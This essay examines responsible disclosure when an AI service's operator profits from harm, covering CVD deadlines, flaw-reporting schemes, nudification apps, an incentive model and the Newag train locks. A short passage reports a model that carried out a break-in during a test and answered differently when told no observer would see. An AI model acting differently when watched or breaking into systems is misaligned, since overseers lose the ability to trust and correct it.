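# Responsible disclosure when the AI operator itself is the source of harm

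## How security flaws are normally reported, and who runs an AI service

In responsible disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw in a product privately tells the company behind it, gives the company time to fix the flaw, and only then tells the public. Many practitioners now call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The practice developed over some thirty years of dealings between security researchers and software makers, and it assumes that the company wants the flaw fixed.

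The operator of an AI service is the organisation that runs it and decides what it does, whether or not it built the underlying model. An operator may know that its service harms people and leave it alone because fixing it would cost money. It may also sell a service whose purpose is harmful, such as a nudification tool, which turns photographs of clothed people into sexual images without their consent. A researcher who finds such a service has to decide whom to tell, and most researchers approach that decision with habits from ordinary security reporting.

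### An ordinary case

Suppose a researcher finds that a common home router obeys commands from any stranger on the internet. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) divides the handling of such a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The guide draws on experience at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such reports since 1988.

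The researcher, called the finder, should be careful to test the fault on their own router, away from anyone else's data, and work out which versions have it. The finder then reports it to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product, usually through a security email address or a web form. A useful report includes the exact version, steps to reproduce the fault, what an attacker could do with it, and any date by which the finder plans to publish.

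Staff at the vendor try to reproduce the fault. If they succeed, they rank it against their other work, and developers write and test a patch, which the finder may check. Throughout this process the finder keeps the fault secret, an arrangement called an embargo. The vendor and finder then publish a description of the fault, usually with a reference number to identify it. The last step is deployment, when the owners of the routers install the patch. Each router remains vulnerable until then.

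When one finder reports a flaw to one vendor, they may need nobody else. Householder and colleagues advise vendors to presume that the finder means well. If the case gets complicated, either side can bring in a coordinator, a neutral body such as CERT/CC or a national incident response team that passes reports between researchers and vendors and mediates between them. Householder and colleagues consider a coordinator most useful when the finder is a novice, when many vendors share the same flaw, or when the parties disagree about how serious it is or when to publish. The coordinator's leverage over a slow vendor is that it will publish the flaw on a set date.

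### The argument over when to publish

Researchers and vendors argued for years over when to publish security flaws. Supporters of full disclosure publish everything they know immediately. They argue that attackers may have already found the flaw, and that customers who don't know about it can't protect themselves or press the vendor for a patch. Vendors mostly preferred private reports, because a public description reaches attackers before a fix exists. Locksmiths had much the same argument about weak locks in the nineteenth century.

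In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked full disclosure in an essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, and the private alternative became known as "responsible disclosure". Householder and colleagues point out that each side can claim the word "responsible". Vendors call it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, and finders call it irresponsible to leave a known fault unpatched. CERT/CC, Microsoft and many others therefore switched to "coordinated", which describes what the parties do and leaves open whether they acted responsibly. The distinction matters when the operator is the source of the harm, because a researcher who goes around the operator is not coordinating with it but may still be acting responsibly.

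CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise policy on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers posted their findings. From 9 October 2000, it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses the 45-day period. The team may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, and later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard. It warns vendors before publishing and includes their position even when it disagrees with them. CERT/CC publishes unpatched vulnerabilities because it has found that when no qualified body does so, the people who discover them often feel they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act.

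The more familiar figure today is 90 days, the deadline set by Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that before the team existed, Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero reserves the word "coordinated" for that older arrangement, while CERT/CC uses it for its own process, which includes a deadline. Under the present rules, the team publishes at day 90 if no patch exists, but allows up to 14 more days if the vendor has one nearly ready. If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. The deadline is 7 days for a flaw that attackers are already using, and if a vendor refuses to issue a patch, the team stops keeping the flaw secret.

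By July 2025, Google Project Zero had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under its 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch. This record comes largely from makers of chips, phones and operating systems, and missing a deadline embarrasses these companies in front of their customers. A deadline puts much less pressure on an operator whose customers came for the harmful feature.

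Disclosure timetables are tightening. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero says publicly that it has reported a flaw within about a week of telling the vendor, but still withholds the details for the usual 90 days. The early notice gives companies further down the supply chain time to prepare to pass on the patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws the AI company finds in other people's software, shortens the 90-day wait for reports made from 1 January 2027, with targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. If a maintainer has not answered within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the case to an outside coordinator.

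### Who stands behind an AI service

A router's maker cannot make it safe alone, because thousands of owners have to install the patch. An AI service usually runs on computers that the operator controls, and people reach it through a website or an app. In CVD terms, the operator is both the vendor and the deployer, who puts the fix in place. Householder and colleagues note that cloud companies in this position can sometimes repair all their systems within minutes of correcting the code. A willing operator can therefore end some problems for every user on the same day. If the operator is unwilling, users have no patch to install, and the researcher has to look at who else keeps the service running.

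A small company might sell a nudification app built on another firm's image model. The company rents servers, offers the app in an app store and takes card payments. A student pays for the app and uploads a photograph of a classmate.

| Who | Part in the example | What they can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the image model | The operator's access, if the model runs on the developer's servers; nothing, if the operator has its own copy |
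| Operator | Runs the app and decides what it does | The harmful feature, or the whole service |
| Host | Rents out the servers | The servers, until the operator rents others |
| App store | Offers the app for download | New downloads; a website stays up |
| Payment firm | Handles the card payments | Income through that firm |
| User | Uploads the photograph | Their own use |
| Person harmed | Appears in the photograph | Nothing |

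Only the operator can remove the harmful feature and leave the rest of the service running. Its suppliers, including the host, the app store, the payment firm and the model developer, can at most withdraw what they provide. The model developer can close the operator's account if the operator sends each photograph to the developer's servers through an API, a connection between one company's software and another's, but it cannot cut off access if the operator has downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A router owner who hears of a fault can at least unplug the router, but the classmate never used the app and may not know that it exists.

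### What counts as a flaw

Security reporting also covers a narrower range of problems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. It defines an incident as a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. It gives "hazard" the same definition as "vulnerability", because safety engineers use the word "hazard" where security professionals use "vulnerability".

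"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms, because a flaw can exist without an attacker or a victim. A chatbot website that lets a stranger read other people's conversations has a vulnerability, which is also a flaw. A chatbot that encourages a distressed person to stop taking medication has a flaw even though nobody broke into anything. If somebody follows that advice and is harmed, that is an incident.

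AI flaws are harder to establish than software bugs. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. One misfiled email proves little, because everyone expects a filter to make some mistakes, but an easy way to get past the filter is worth reporting. So the finder may need to show how often a bad output appears. Fixing the flaw may mean retraining the model or changing what it is for. Users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using, and once the operator has changed it, the finder may be unable to reproduce the behaviour.

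Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under that definition, a nudification tool that works as advertised has no flaw. Longpre and colleagues' definition refers to an "implicit policy" but leaves open whose policy counts. Since the policy need not be the operator's own, the definition can readily cover a service that does harm by design.

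### Building a reporting system for AI

In their 2024 paper, Cattell and colleagues proposed a version of CVD for AI. Each vendor would publish an extended model card stating what a system is for and which weaknesses the vendor does not expect to repair soon. A reporter would submit sample inputs and outputs and argue that they contradict the card. Software would check that the behaviour occurs. If the vendor rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data before ruling. For general-purpose models, a use that became common would come into scope even if the vendor had not planned for it.

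The panel addresses a weakness of ordinary CVD, in which a finder can do little except go public if the vendor rejects the report. It was tried at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference, where participants worked from detailed model cards and a panel settled disputes. But the vendor writes the card, and Cattell and colleagues assume that vendors gain from hearing about their flaws. An operator that profits from the harm could write that harm into its statement of intent.

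In March 2025 a group of 34 authors proposed sending flaw reports to many more people. Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. It includes a standard report form, bounties for finding flaws, and safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith research. The plan centres on a Disclosure Coordination Center. Because a flaw in one model often appears in similar ones, the center would send each report to everyone with a role in fixing it: data providers, developers, hosting services, app makers, distribution platforms, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. This is the most useful part of the plan for a researcher dealing with an unhelpful operator, because the hosting service would learn of the problem even if the operator didn't pass on the report.

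No such center existed, so Longpre and colleagues looked at what researchers could use in the meantime. They compared 12 reporting forms and schemes. Four accept reports only on the developer's own systems: one each from Anthropic and Google, and two from OpenAI. The other eight accept reports on any system:

- CERT/CC
- CISA, the US cybersecurity agency
- MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems
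- the AI Vulnerability Database
- 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform
- the AI Incident Database
- AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies
- the OECD's reporting framework

Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports (Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's). Nine offer a path to public disclosure, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations.

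Someone with a complaint about an obscure operator has few useful options. Each of the four company forms can help only if the service runs on that company's model, and three of them accept only security vulnerabilities. CERT/CC also accepts only vulnerabilities, and CISA only security incidents. The OECD has no public form yet, though some governments use its framework among themselves. Most of the remaining options are databases, which can record a harm but not stop it.

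Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to connect these channels. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves real or synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, even for most researchers, and few of the 12 existing forms warn people about this. If the reporter answers yes to the CSAM question, the system blocks the ordinary submission and directs them to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the reporter fills in between six and about thirty fields, depending on the earlier answers. The system then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download without giving a name or leaving a copy on the server, or send to any combination of developers, coordinators, security agencies and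 databases at the same time.

The system's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination, and it does not prepare filings for regulators such as the EU AI Office. Their list of recipient types does not include app stores or payment firms, so researchers have to write to those companies directly.

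## Why researchers tell the vendor first, and when the reasons fail

The case for telling the vendor first depends on several beliefs about the vendor. Researchers seldom spell them out, because they usually hold for a company like a router maker. Written as premises, they are:

1. The vendor can fix the flaw.
2. The vendor wants to fix it, or a publication deadline will make it do so.
3. The fix ends the harm.
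4. Until the fix is ready, secrecy protects users more than it endangers them.
5. The vendor will treat the person who reports the flaw fairly.

If all five are true, the researcher should report privately and keep quiet until the fix is out. If the vendor can't or won't end the harm, a private report achieves little. If secrecy protects nobody, the researcher may still want to tell the vendor, but has no reason to wait before telling others. Fair treatment matters because a researcher who expects a lawsuit may not report at all.

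The security writer Bruce Schneier (2018), in *Oracle and "Responsible Disclosure"*, describes responsible disclosure as a tacit agreement that researchers hold back their findings while vendors fix flaws quickly and don't harass them. Schneier was commenting on a researcher who had published an unpatched flaw in Oracle's software because the company had a history of ignoring vulnerabilities and harassing the people who found them. Oracle at least wanted its software to be secure. An operator that causes the harm itself may have no interest in fixing the problem or leaving researchers alone.

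### Whether the operator can and will end the harm

An operator that harms people on purpose can usually stop, but one that means no harm and runs its service on somebody else's model may not be able to. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice because of how a developer trained the underlying model, the operator can add filters and warnings, but only the developer can retrain the model. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who asked them where to report flaws that involved several AI developers. The answer was often to file a separate report with each developer.

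Willingness is harder to judge from outside, but a company's reporting policy gives some evidence because it lists what the company will treat as a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 companies' policies mentioned AI flaws, and many of those excluded the kinds of behaviour that hurt people. The policies excluded harmful or insecure output in 12 of 22 mentions, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) in eight of 11, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in six of seven.

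Seven companies explained their exclusions by saying the model was behaving as expected, and eight by saying the reporter could not show enough impact. Google says in its policy that abuse risks "are often inherent to product features". Google also runs a separate channel for abuse reports, so an exclusion doesn't prove that a company is indifferent. But even a well-known company may tell a researcher that the harmful behaviour they reported isn't a flaw. Piao and colleagues took their companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for buyers. Those lists are unlikely to include obscure consumer apps, which probably have reporting channels less often.

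A vendor may not act even on a clear report of a technical fault. Piao and colleagues cite work by Boucher and colleagues, who told the makers of several commercial language systems that one imperceptible change to a text's encoding could fool their software. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the makers did not fix the fault at the time.

The second premise can hold even when a vendor is reluctant, because a deadline can push it to act. Schneier argues that where no regulation requires vendors to fix flaws quickly, the threat of disclosure is the only incentive researchers can impose. The threat works if publicity would hurt the vendor more than fixing the flaw would, which isn't the case for some operators.

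A fix may also leave much of the harm in place. If the nudification app's operator removes the feature, the pictures its customers have already saved can keep circulating at the classmate's school. An operator can also block only the exact prompts in the report while similar prompts still work, so the researcher has to test the service again. When the whole purpose of a service is harmful, the only complete fix is to stop selling it.

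### What secrecy protects

Even with an honest vendor, attackers may find the flaw during the embargo, and that risk has risen quickly. Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure* calls the repair times encouraged by Project Zero's 90-day policy "clearly insufficient" now that attackers can use AI. Several people are now more likely to find the same bug, and attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero will therefore shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026) in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

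Other people who handle security reports describe the same change. Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote in an April discussion that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues while those issues were still under embargo. Another participant had argued that everyone should treat a flaw found by a language model as already public. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough description. The developer could have used the exploit well before the public patch was available.

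Some people still defend embargoes. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust. Project Zero's new deadlines also leave vendors some private time to write a patch. The dispute is about how long secrecy does more good than harm. Everyone in it assumes that a stranger could misuse the information, which is not true for some AI harms.

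Suppose a researcher finds two problems with the nudification app. The folder of uploaded photographs is open to anyone who knows its web address, and the app makes sexual images of people without their consent.

The open folder is a security hole in a harmful service. If the researcher published its address, strangers could download photographs of the classmate and everyone else whose picture a customer had uploaded. Secrecy protects these victims, even though the operator put them at risk. The researcher should keep the address secret until somebody closes the folder, and may have to tell the operator that it is open. Closing it will also slightly improve the app, which is uncomfortable, but the people in the photographs will be safer.

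Secrecy doesn't protect victims when the harm is the service's own behaviour. Customers of an app that makes fake nudes already know what it does, because the operator advertises it. A stranger who reads the researcher's findings learns no new way to hurt anyone. If the researcher waits 90 days to publish, the app keeps selling images and the operator avoids bad publicity during that time.

A researcher can tell the two kinds of finding apart by asking what the report would let a malicious reader do that they couldn't do before. The answer sometimes differs between parts of one report. For example, a general-purpose image generator might refuse to undress people in photographs unless the user phrases the request in a certain way, and its operator may have known about this for months and done nothing. A researcher could publish the fact that the filter fails, which the public could use, and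 withhold the exact phrasing, which would help people abuse the tool. However, the case Schneier reports suggests that a hint may be enough for someone with an AI agent to find the rest.

When one service has both kinds of problem, the researcher can handle them on separate timetables. The order matters because a news story about the app, if published before the folder was closed, would send curious strangers to its website.

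### How the operator treats the reporter

In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), five security agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom advise companies on working with researchers. They acknowledge that researchers have faced threats for good-faith work, and they recommend a safe harbour to address this. In their sample wording, the company agrees to treat the research as authorised.

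A promise of safe harbour has to come from the company itself. Among the policies Piao and colleagues collected, 67% of those that mention AI flaws include some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that don't. Companies without a policy have made no such promise. An operator that profits from the harm has little reason to protect the people who investigate it, and it learns from a private report who they are and what they know.

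A company's mistreatment of a researcher does not automatically justify publication. In *Who's Really to Blame When a White Hat Goes Gray?*, ethics columnist Cherepanova (2026) answers a manager whose software company had fallen out with a researcher, who then released working attack code. Cherepanova finds the release hard to defend, because the mistreatment doesn't cancel the foreseeable harm to the company's customers. But the company also owed those customers a reporting process fair enough to keep researchers cooperating. Cherepanova describes disclosure as a three-way relationship between company, researcher and user, in which the user is harmed when the other two fall out.

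This is a good argument against publishing the address of the open folder, but it is much weaker against describing what the nudification app does, because that description contains no attack code. The roles are also different here. The app's user is the student who uploads the photograph, and the classmate who is harmed isn't one of Cherepanova's three parties.

### What the CERT guide advises

In its guide, CERT/CC asks everyone in a disclosure to begin by presuming that the others mean well, because many things can go wrong and malice is often not the cause.

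In 2015, Ammar Askar published a flaw in the game Minecraft that he had already reported to its maker, Mojang. The company had twice ignored his requests for news, and he concluded that it had done nothing. In fact Mojang had tried to fix the flaw but had failed to test the fix against the example he had supplied. Askar later wrote that a final warning would probably have been right. CERT/CC's *Somebody Stops Replying* uses the episode to recommend such a warning even when a vendor has gone silent, perhaps with a draft of what the researcher plans to publish.

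The presumption has limits, which CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out problem by problem:

| Problem | CERT/CC's advice to the reporter |
|---|---|
| The vendor stops replying | Treat it as non-responsive after repeated attempts and at least two weeks of silence, if an agreed embargo date has passed or, where none was set, six weeks have gone by since its last reply. Then publish, with a few days' warning, or bring in a coordinator. |
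| The vendor reviews the report and declines to act | The reporter's implied obligation to the vendor is over. Publish or bring in a coordinator. |
| The vendor has a record of threatening or punishing reporters | Report anonymously, ask a coordinator to pass the report on without a name, or publish, anonymously if need be. |
| The vendor misses the deadline | Consider an extension if it is cooperating and has a reasonable explanation. Nobody has to wait indefinitely. |
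| Attackers are already using the flaw | The embargo no longer serves a purpose. Be ready to go public at once with whatever advice is available. |

CERT/CC considers public awareness worthwhile even when a vendor's past behaviour makes reporting to the vendor first infeasible. CERT/CC knows of no requirement that finders report to the vendor at all, and calls an embargo a courtesy the reporter extends.

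These rules give a researcher more freedom than the phrase "responsible disclosure" suggests. An operator that replies that its app works as intended and won't be changed has declined to act, so under CERT/CC's rule the researcher does not have to wait any longer. The advice on active attacks arguably applies from the first day to a service that is harmful by design, because people are already using it to cause harm.

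However, none of the 21 problems on CERT/CC's list is a vendor that intends the harm. The tests for a bad vendor are whether it answers reporters, keeps to dates and refrains from threats. An operator could pass them all while earning money from the harm every day. It would look cooperative as it thanked the researcher, asked for more detail and requested an extension. Presuming benevolence is reasonable when the researcher knows nothing about the vendor, but a researcher who has seen an operator advertise fake nudes already knows a good deal about it before making contact.

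CERT/CC's advice also assumes that publication helps people protect themselves. CERT/CC suggests publishing early when coordination has plainly failed, since users could use the information to defend their systems. The classmate has no system to defend, so publication can help them only if it leads somebody else to act against the operator.

### An economic model of deadlines

Economists have studied why a deadline leads a vendor to patch sooner than it otherwise would. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a social planner, representing a body like CERT/CC, that sets a "protected period" before it publishes a flaw. The vendor then chooses when to release its patch.

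Developing a patch faster costs the vendor more. A delay leaves its customers open to attack for longer, but the vendor bears only part of their losses, through lost sales or damage to its reputation. It therefore tends to release the patch later than would be best for society.

The planner can correct this by shortening the protected period. After publication, every attacker knows about the flaw, so customers without a patch lose more, and so does the vendor, which bears a share of their loss. To avoid that, the vendor works faster, and in some cases it releases the patch on the day the period ends. But a period too short for the vendor to finish leaves customers exposed without a patch. The best deadline balances the gain from hurrying the vendor against this risk.

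Arora and colleagues also let the vendor choose the quality of the patch, and found that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. In another version of the model, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by turning off the affected feature. This can give the planner more leverage, which shortens the protected period.

In this model, the deadline puts pressure on the vendor because publication hurts customers and the vendor bears part of their loss. Neither effect is reliable when a service is harmful by design. The people who suffer may not be customers, so the operator may bear almost none of their loss, and publication brings no new wave of attacks. Without those attacks, the planner also has much less reason to be cautious about short deadlines. For publication to move such an operator, the pressure has to come from somewhere else, such as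 the press, a regulator or a company it depends on.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration. Its figures are invented, and it is far simpler than the model of Arora and colleagues. Suppose an operator ends a harm only if doing so is worth more than it costs:

**(λh + p − r) × N > F**

- *h* is the harm the service does each day, in dollars.
- *λ* (lambda) is the share of that harm that the operator bears, for instance through refunds or lost customers.
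- *p* is the daily cost to the operator of outside pressure, such as bad press.
- *r* is the daily income that the operator earns from the harm.
- *N* is the number of days over which the operator counts these amounts.
- *F* is the one-off cost of the fix.

The part in brackets is what the operator saves on each day without the harm. The operator avoids the pressure and its share of the damage, but gives up the income. Suppose *h* is $10,000, *N* is 90 days and *F* is $100,000.

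| Situation | λ | p | r | Value of fixing | Does it fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator bears a fifth of the harm; private report | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | $180,000 | Yes |
| Operator bears a fiftieth; private report | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | $18,000 | No |
| Operator bears a fiftieth; publicity | 0.02 | $2,000 | 0 | $198,000 | Yes |
| The same publicity, but the harm earns money | 0.02 | $2,000 | $5,000 | −$252,000 | No |

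An operator that bears a fifth of the harm will act once it learns of the problem, but one that bears only a fiftieth will read the same report and do nothing, even though the harm to other people is just as large. Publicity that costs the second operator $2,000 a day is enough to make it act.

That publicity fails once the harm earns the operator $5,000 a day, because pressure would then have to exceed about $5,911 a day to make the fix worthwhile. Even if the operator could remove the feature for nothing, pressure would still have to exceed $4,800 a day. Extra time makes fixing less worthwhile, because the operator loses money every day without the harmful feature. Over 180 days, the value of fixing falls to −$504,000.

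The other way to change the result is to reduce the operator's income from the harm, *r*. With publicity still at $2,000 a day, a supplier such as a payment firm would have to cut *r* from $5,000 to below about $1,089. A smaller cut can also work when combined with more pressure. If the payment firm halved *r* to $2,500, the pressure needed would fall to about $3,411 a day. Cutting income without any pressure is not enough in this example, because an operator with no income from the harm and no publicity is in the situation shown in the second row of the table. In practice, the operator might close the service anyway to save the rent on its servers.

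The example leaves out a lot. It assumes that pressure stays constant for 90 days, but newspapers usually lose interest sooner. If the publicity in the third row lasted only ten days, the value of fixing would be $38,000 and the operator would do better to wait. The example also assumes that pressure doesn't affect income, but a news story about a nudification app may bring the app customers. A researcher can rarely observe any of these quantities, and putting a dollar figure on what happens to the classmate is partly a moral judgement.

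The formula also gives the operator only two choices, to fix the harm or to carry on. An operator can also hide the feature from reviewers, change its name or move to another payment firm, and any of these may cost less than *F*. Some operators also don't calculate. One that hasn't noticed the harm might stop as soon as somebody points it out, even where the formula predicts it would carry on.

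## How to tell a careless operator from an indifferent or complicit one

A private report alerts a careless operator to a harm it has missed, but an operator that profits from the harm already knows about it and learns only that someone is investigating. Researchers therefore need some idea of which kind of operator they are dealing with before they decide whom to tell, and they usually have little evidence beyond the service itself and the public record.

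### Three kinds of operator

An operator is careless if it does not know about a harm and will act once somebody tells it. It is indifferent if it knows about the harm but does not act because it decides that acting is not worth the money or effort. It is complicit if it intends the harm, profits from it or hides it.

Here, "profits from it" means that the operator earns income it would lose if the harm stopped, which is *r* in the formula above. The definition is this narrow because almost every paid service earns something from harmful use. An image generator, for example, collects the same monthly fee from a customer who draws castles as from one who makes fake nudes of classmates. If the income that depends on the harm is tiny compared with the rest of the business, the operator is more likely to be indifferent.

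Each label describes an operator's relation to one harm at one time. The nudification app's operator is complicit in the fake nudes, but it may be careless about the open folder of photographs. A careless operator becomes indifferent if it reads a clear report and decides to do nothing, and complicit if it then hides the problem.

Calling an operator careless also means predicting that it will act once it knows about the problem, and nobody can confirm that without telling the operator. Even then, the response can be misleading. Mojang seemed indifferent to Ammar Askar's report of a flaw in Minecraft because it ignored his messages, but it had tried to fix the flaw. In a large company, a complaint can also sit in a support inbox without reaching anyone who can act on it.

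### What an outsider can observe

A researcher can look for evidence on five questions. No single row of this table is enough to classify an operator, and an operator may fall in different columns on different rows.

| Question | Careless | Indifferent | Complicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it know? | Nobody had told it, and the harm was not obvious | It had complaints, reports or press coverage | It advertised the harm or wrote code to produce it |
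| What could it have done? | It had a remedy available but had not looked for one | It knew of a remedy that its rivals already use | It could stop at once, but would lose its product |
| What did it earn? | Little or nothing from the harm | Mostly the money it saved by not fixing it | Much of its income |
| How did it answer earlier reports? | It had none, or it fixed the problem | It thanked people and did nothing | It denied everything, made threats or changed its name |
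| Did it hide the behaviour? | No | Rarely, since hiding takes work | It showed inspectors something different |

An operator's own advertisements are the best evidence of what it knew. A researcher can judge what it could have done by comparing it with its rivals. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a study by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 apps that put one person's face on another's picture. They found that 109 would make deepfake nudes and 16 more blocked only some attempts. The other 30 presumably blocked every attempt, so even makers of cheap apps can build a safeguard. But operators market these apps as toys for making friends laugh, and some may never have tried uploading a nude picture, so an app's ability to do harm is weak evidence that its operator wants it to.

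Earnings give a company a motive to tolerate harm, but many innocent companies have the same motive. *Broken Promises*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, suggests that Meta tolerates rule-breaking by GatherOne, an advertising partner in the Chinese market whose network ran ads for nudification apps. Meta supplies the advertising rather than the AI services, but the same reasoning applies to AI operators. GatherOne says it generates more than 30,000 ads a month, so Meta had business to lose, but the figure does not show how much of that business came from nudification ads or that anyone at Meta took the potential loss into account. Meta told Bloomberg News that it takes "aggressive steps" against such apps.

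A record of earlier reports is stronger evidence because it bears directly on what a company knew. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* compared new ads with those the publication had already reported to Meta, and found that at least 5,909 of the ads in its sample promoted domains or publishers from those earlier reports. Meta already had the names, so this is hard to call carelessness. However, one department could have failed to pass the list to another, and an outside researcher can't easily distinguish that from a decision to do nothing.

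### Why concealment is the strongest evidence

To hide a behaviour from inspectors, somebody has to know about it, expect the inspectors to object, and work to stop them seeing it. A careless operator doesn't know there is anything to hide, and an indifferent one is trying to save effort, so concealment points to complicity. It also shows that the operator knew about the behaviour, which is otherwise the hardest thing to establish from outside.

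Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose that 10% of operators of a certain kind of app are complicit, and that 95% of the complicit operators charge their customers, as do 70% of the others. Finding a price list then raises the chance that an operator is complicit from 10% to only about 13%. If 60% of complicit operators disguise what the app does, and only 2% of the others appear to, finding a disguise raises the chance from 10% to about 77%.

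That result depends heavily on the 2%. If innocent causes produced the same appearance in 10% of the other operators, the chance of complicity would be only 40%. A researcher who sees a service behave differently for different people should rule out at least these explanations:

- The operator is testing two versions of its service on randomly chosen users, or releasing a new version gradually.
- It is following different laws in different countries, or keeping adult material from children.
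- Its defences against automated visitors are blocking the researcher's tools.
- An intruder, a contractor or an advertising partner added the harmful part without the operator's knowledge.
- The model's answers vary by chance, so the researcher has seen ordinary variation.

With AI, another possibility is that the model itself reacts to being watched. Anthropic questioned its model Claude Mythos 5 about a break-in the model had carried out during a test. The model was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, though nobody had programmed it to do that. A difference between watched and unwatched behaviour is therefore weaker evidence against an AI operator than against the maker of ordinary software, unless the researcher can find human-written code that causes the difference.

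A researcher can find what triggers the harmful behaviour by changing one thing at a time and repeating each test often enough to rule out chance. The researcher can then ask who is prevented from seeing the behaviour. Differences between countries may reflect their laws, but it is much harder to explain innocently why the behaviour is hidden from the people who would object to it. Volkswagen's diesel software, for example, recognised emissions tests and cut emissions while they were running.

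Operators can also conceal what they do from their suppliers. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes nudification websites that display familiar payment options to reassure customers but often route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which hides it from banks.

A lack of disguise proves much less. Many nudification tools advertise openly, and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made sexualised pictures of real people in public view in January 2026.

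### The Newag trains

Newag, a Polish manufacturer, makes the Impuls passenger train, which several Polish railways use. The dispute over these trains concerns ordinary software, but it illustrates how researchers can show that a fault looks deliberate, and how much that leaves unproved.

An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), serviced Impuls trains for the Lower Silesian Railway, and the trains would not run afterwards. According to RailTarget, a railway news site, SPS tried to tow one of the dead trains with a working one, but the working train also stopped when workers coupled the two. Another Impuls stopped in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of the trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not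 mention one. SPS faced a penalty of several thousand zlotys for each day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers.

The group copied the software from the trains' on-board computers and decompiled it into a form people can read. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that they found code that locked a train under certain conditions. Some conditions used GPS and applied when the train was inside areas that covered the yards of independent workshops. Another applied when a train had not moved for more than 21 days. According to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts*, the code also reacted when a workshop replaced certain parts without a serial number approved by the manufacturer.

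One train, number 31WE-015, locked itself on 21 November and 21 December each year and unlocked itself on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. Dragon Sector unlocked the other trains by changing stored settings, but it left this one alone because the fix required altering the program, and the train would then have needed a new certificate before it could legally run.

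Dragon Sector reported its findings to CERT Polska, the national incident response team, in December 2022. CERT Polska considered them credible, which matters because SPS was paying the researchers and had its own money at stake. The official response was slow, and the public heard about the locks only in late 2023, when the news outlets Onet and Zaufana Trzecia Strona published the story. By February 2024 a parliamentary committee was questioning Newag and the railways.

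Newag denies that it put in the locks. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors had tampered with the software. In April 2024 its spokesperson told Woźniak that the source code contained no such function. He was also passed a theory that hackers working for SPS had made the trains "go crazy" through changes they did not understand. Newag also asked Poland's Internal Security Agency for special surveillance of everyone who had attended Oh My Hack!, a conference where members of Dragon Sector had presented their findings.

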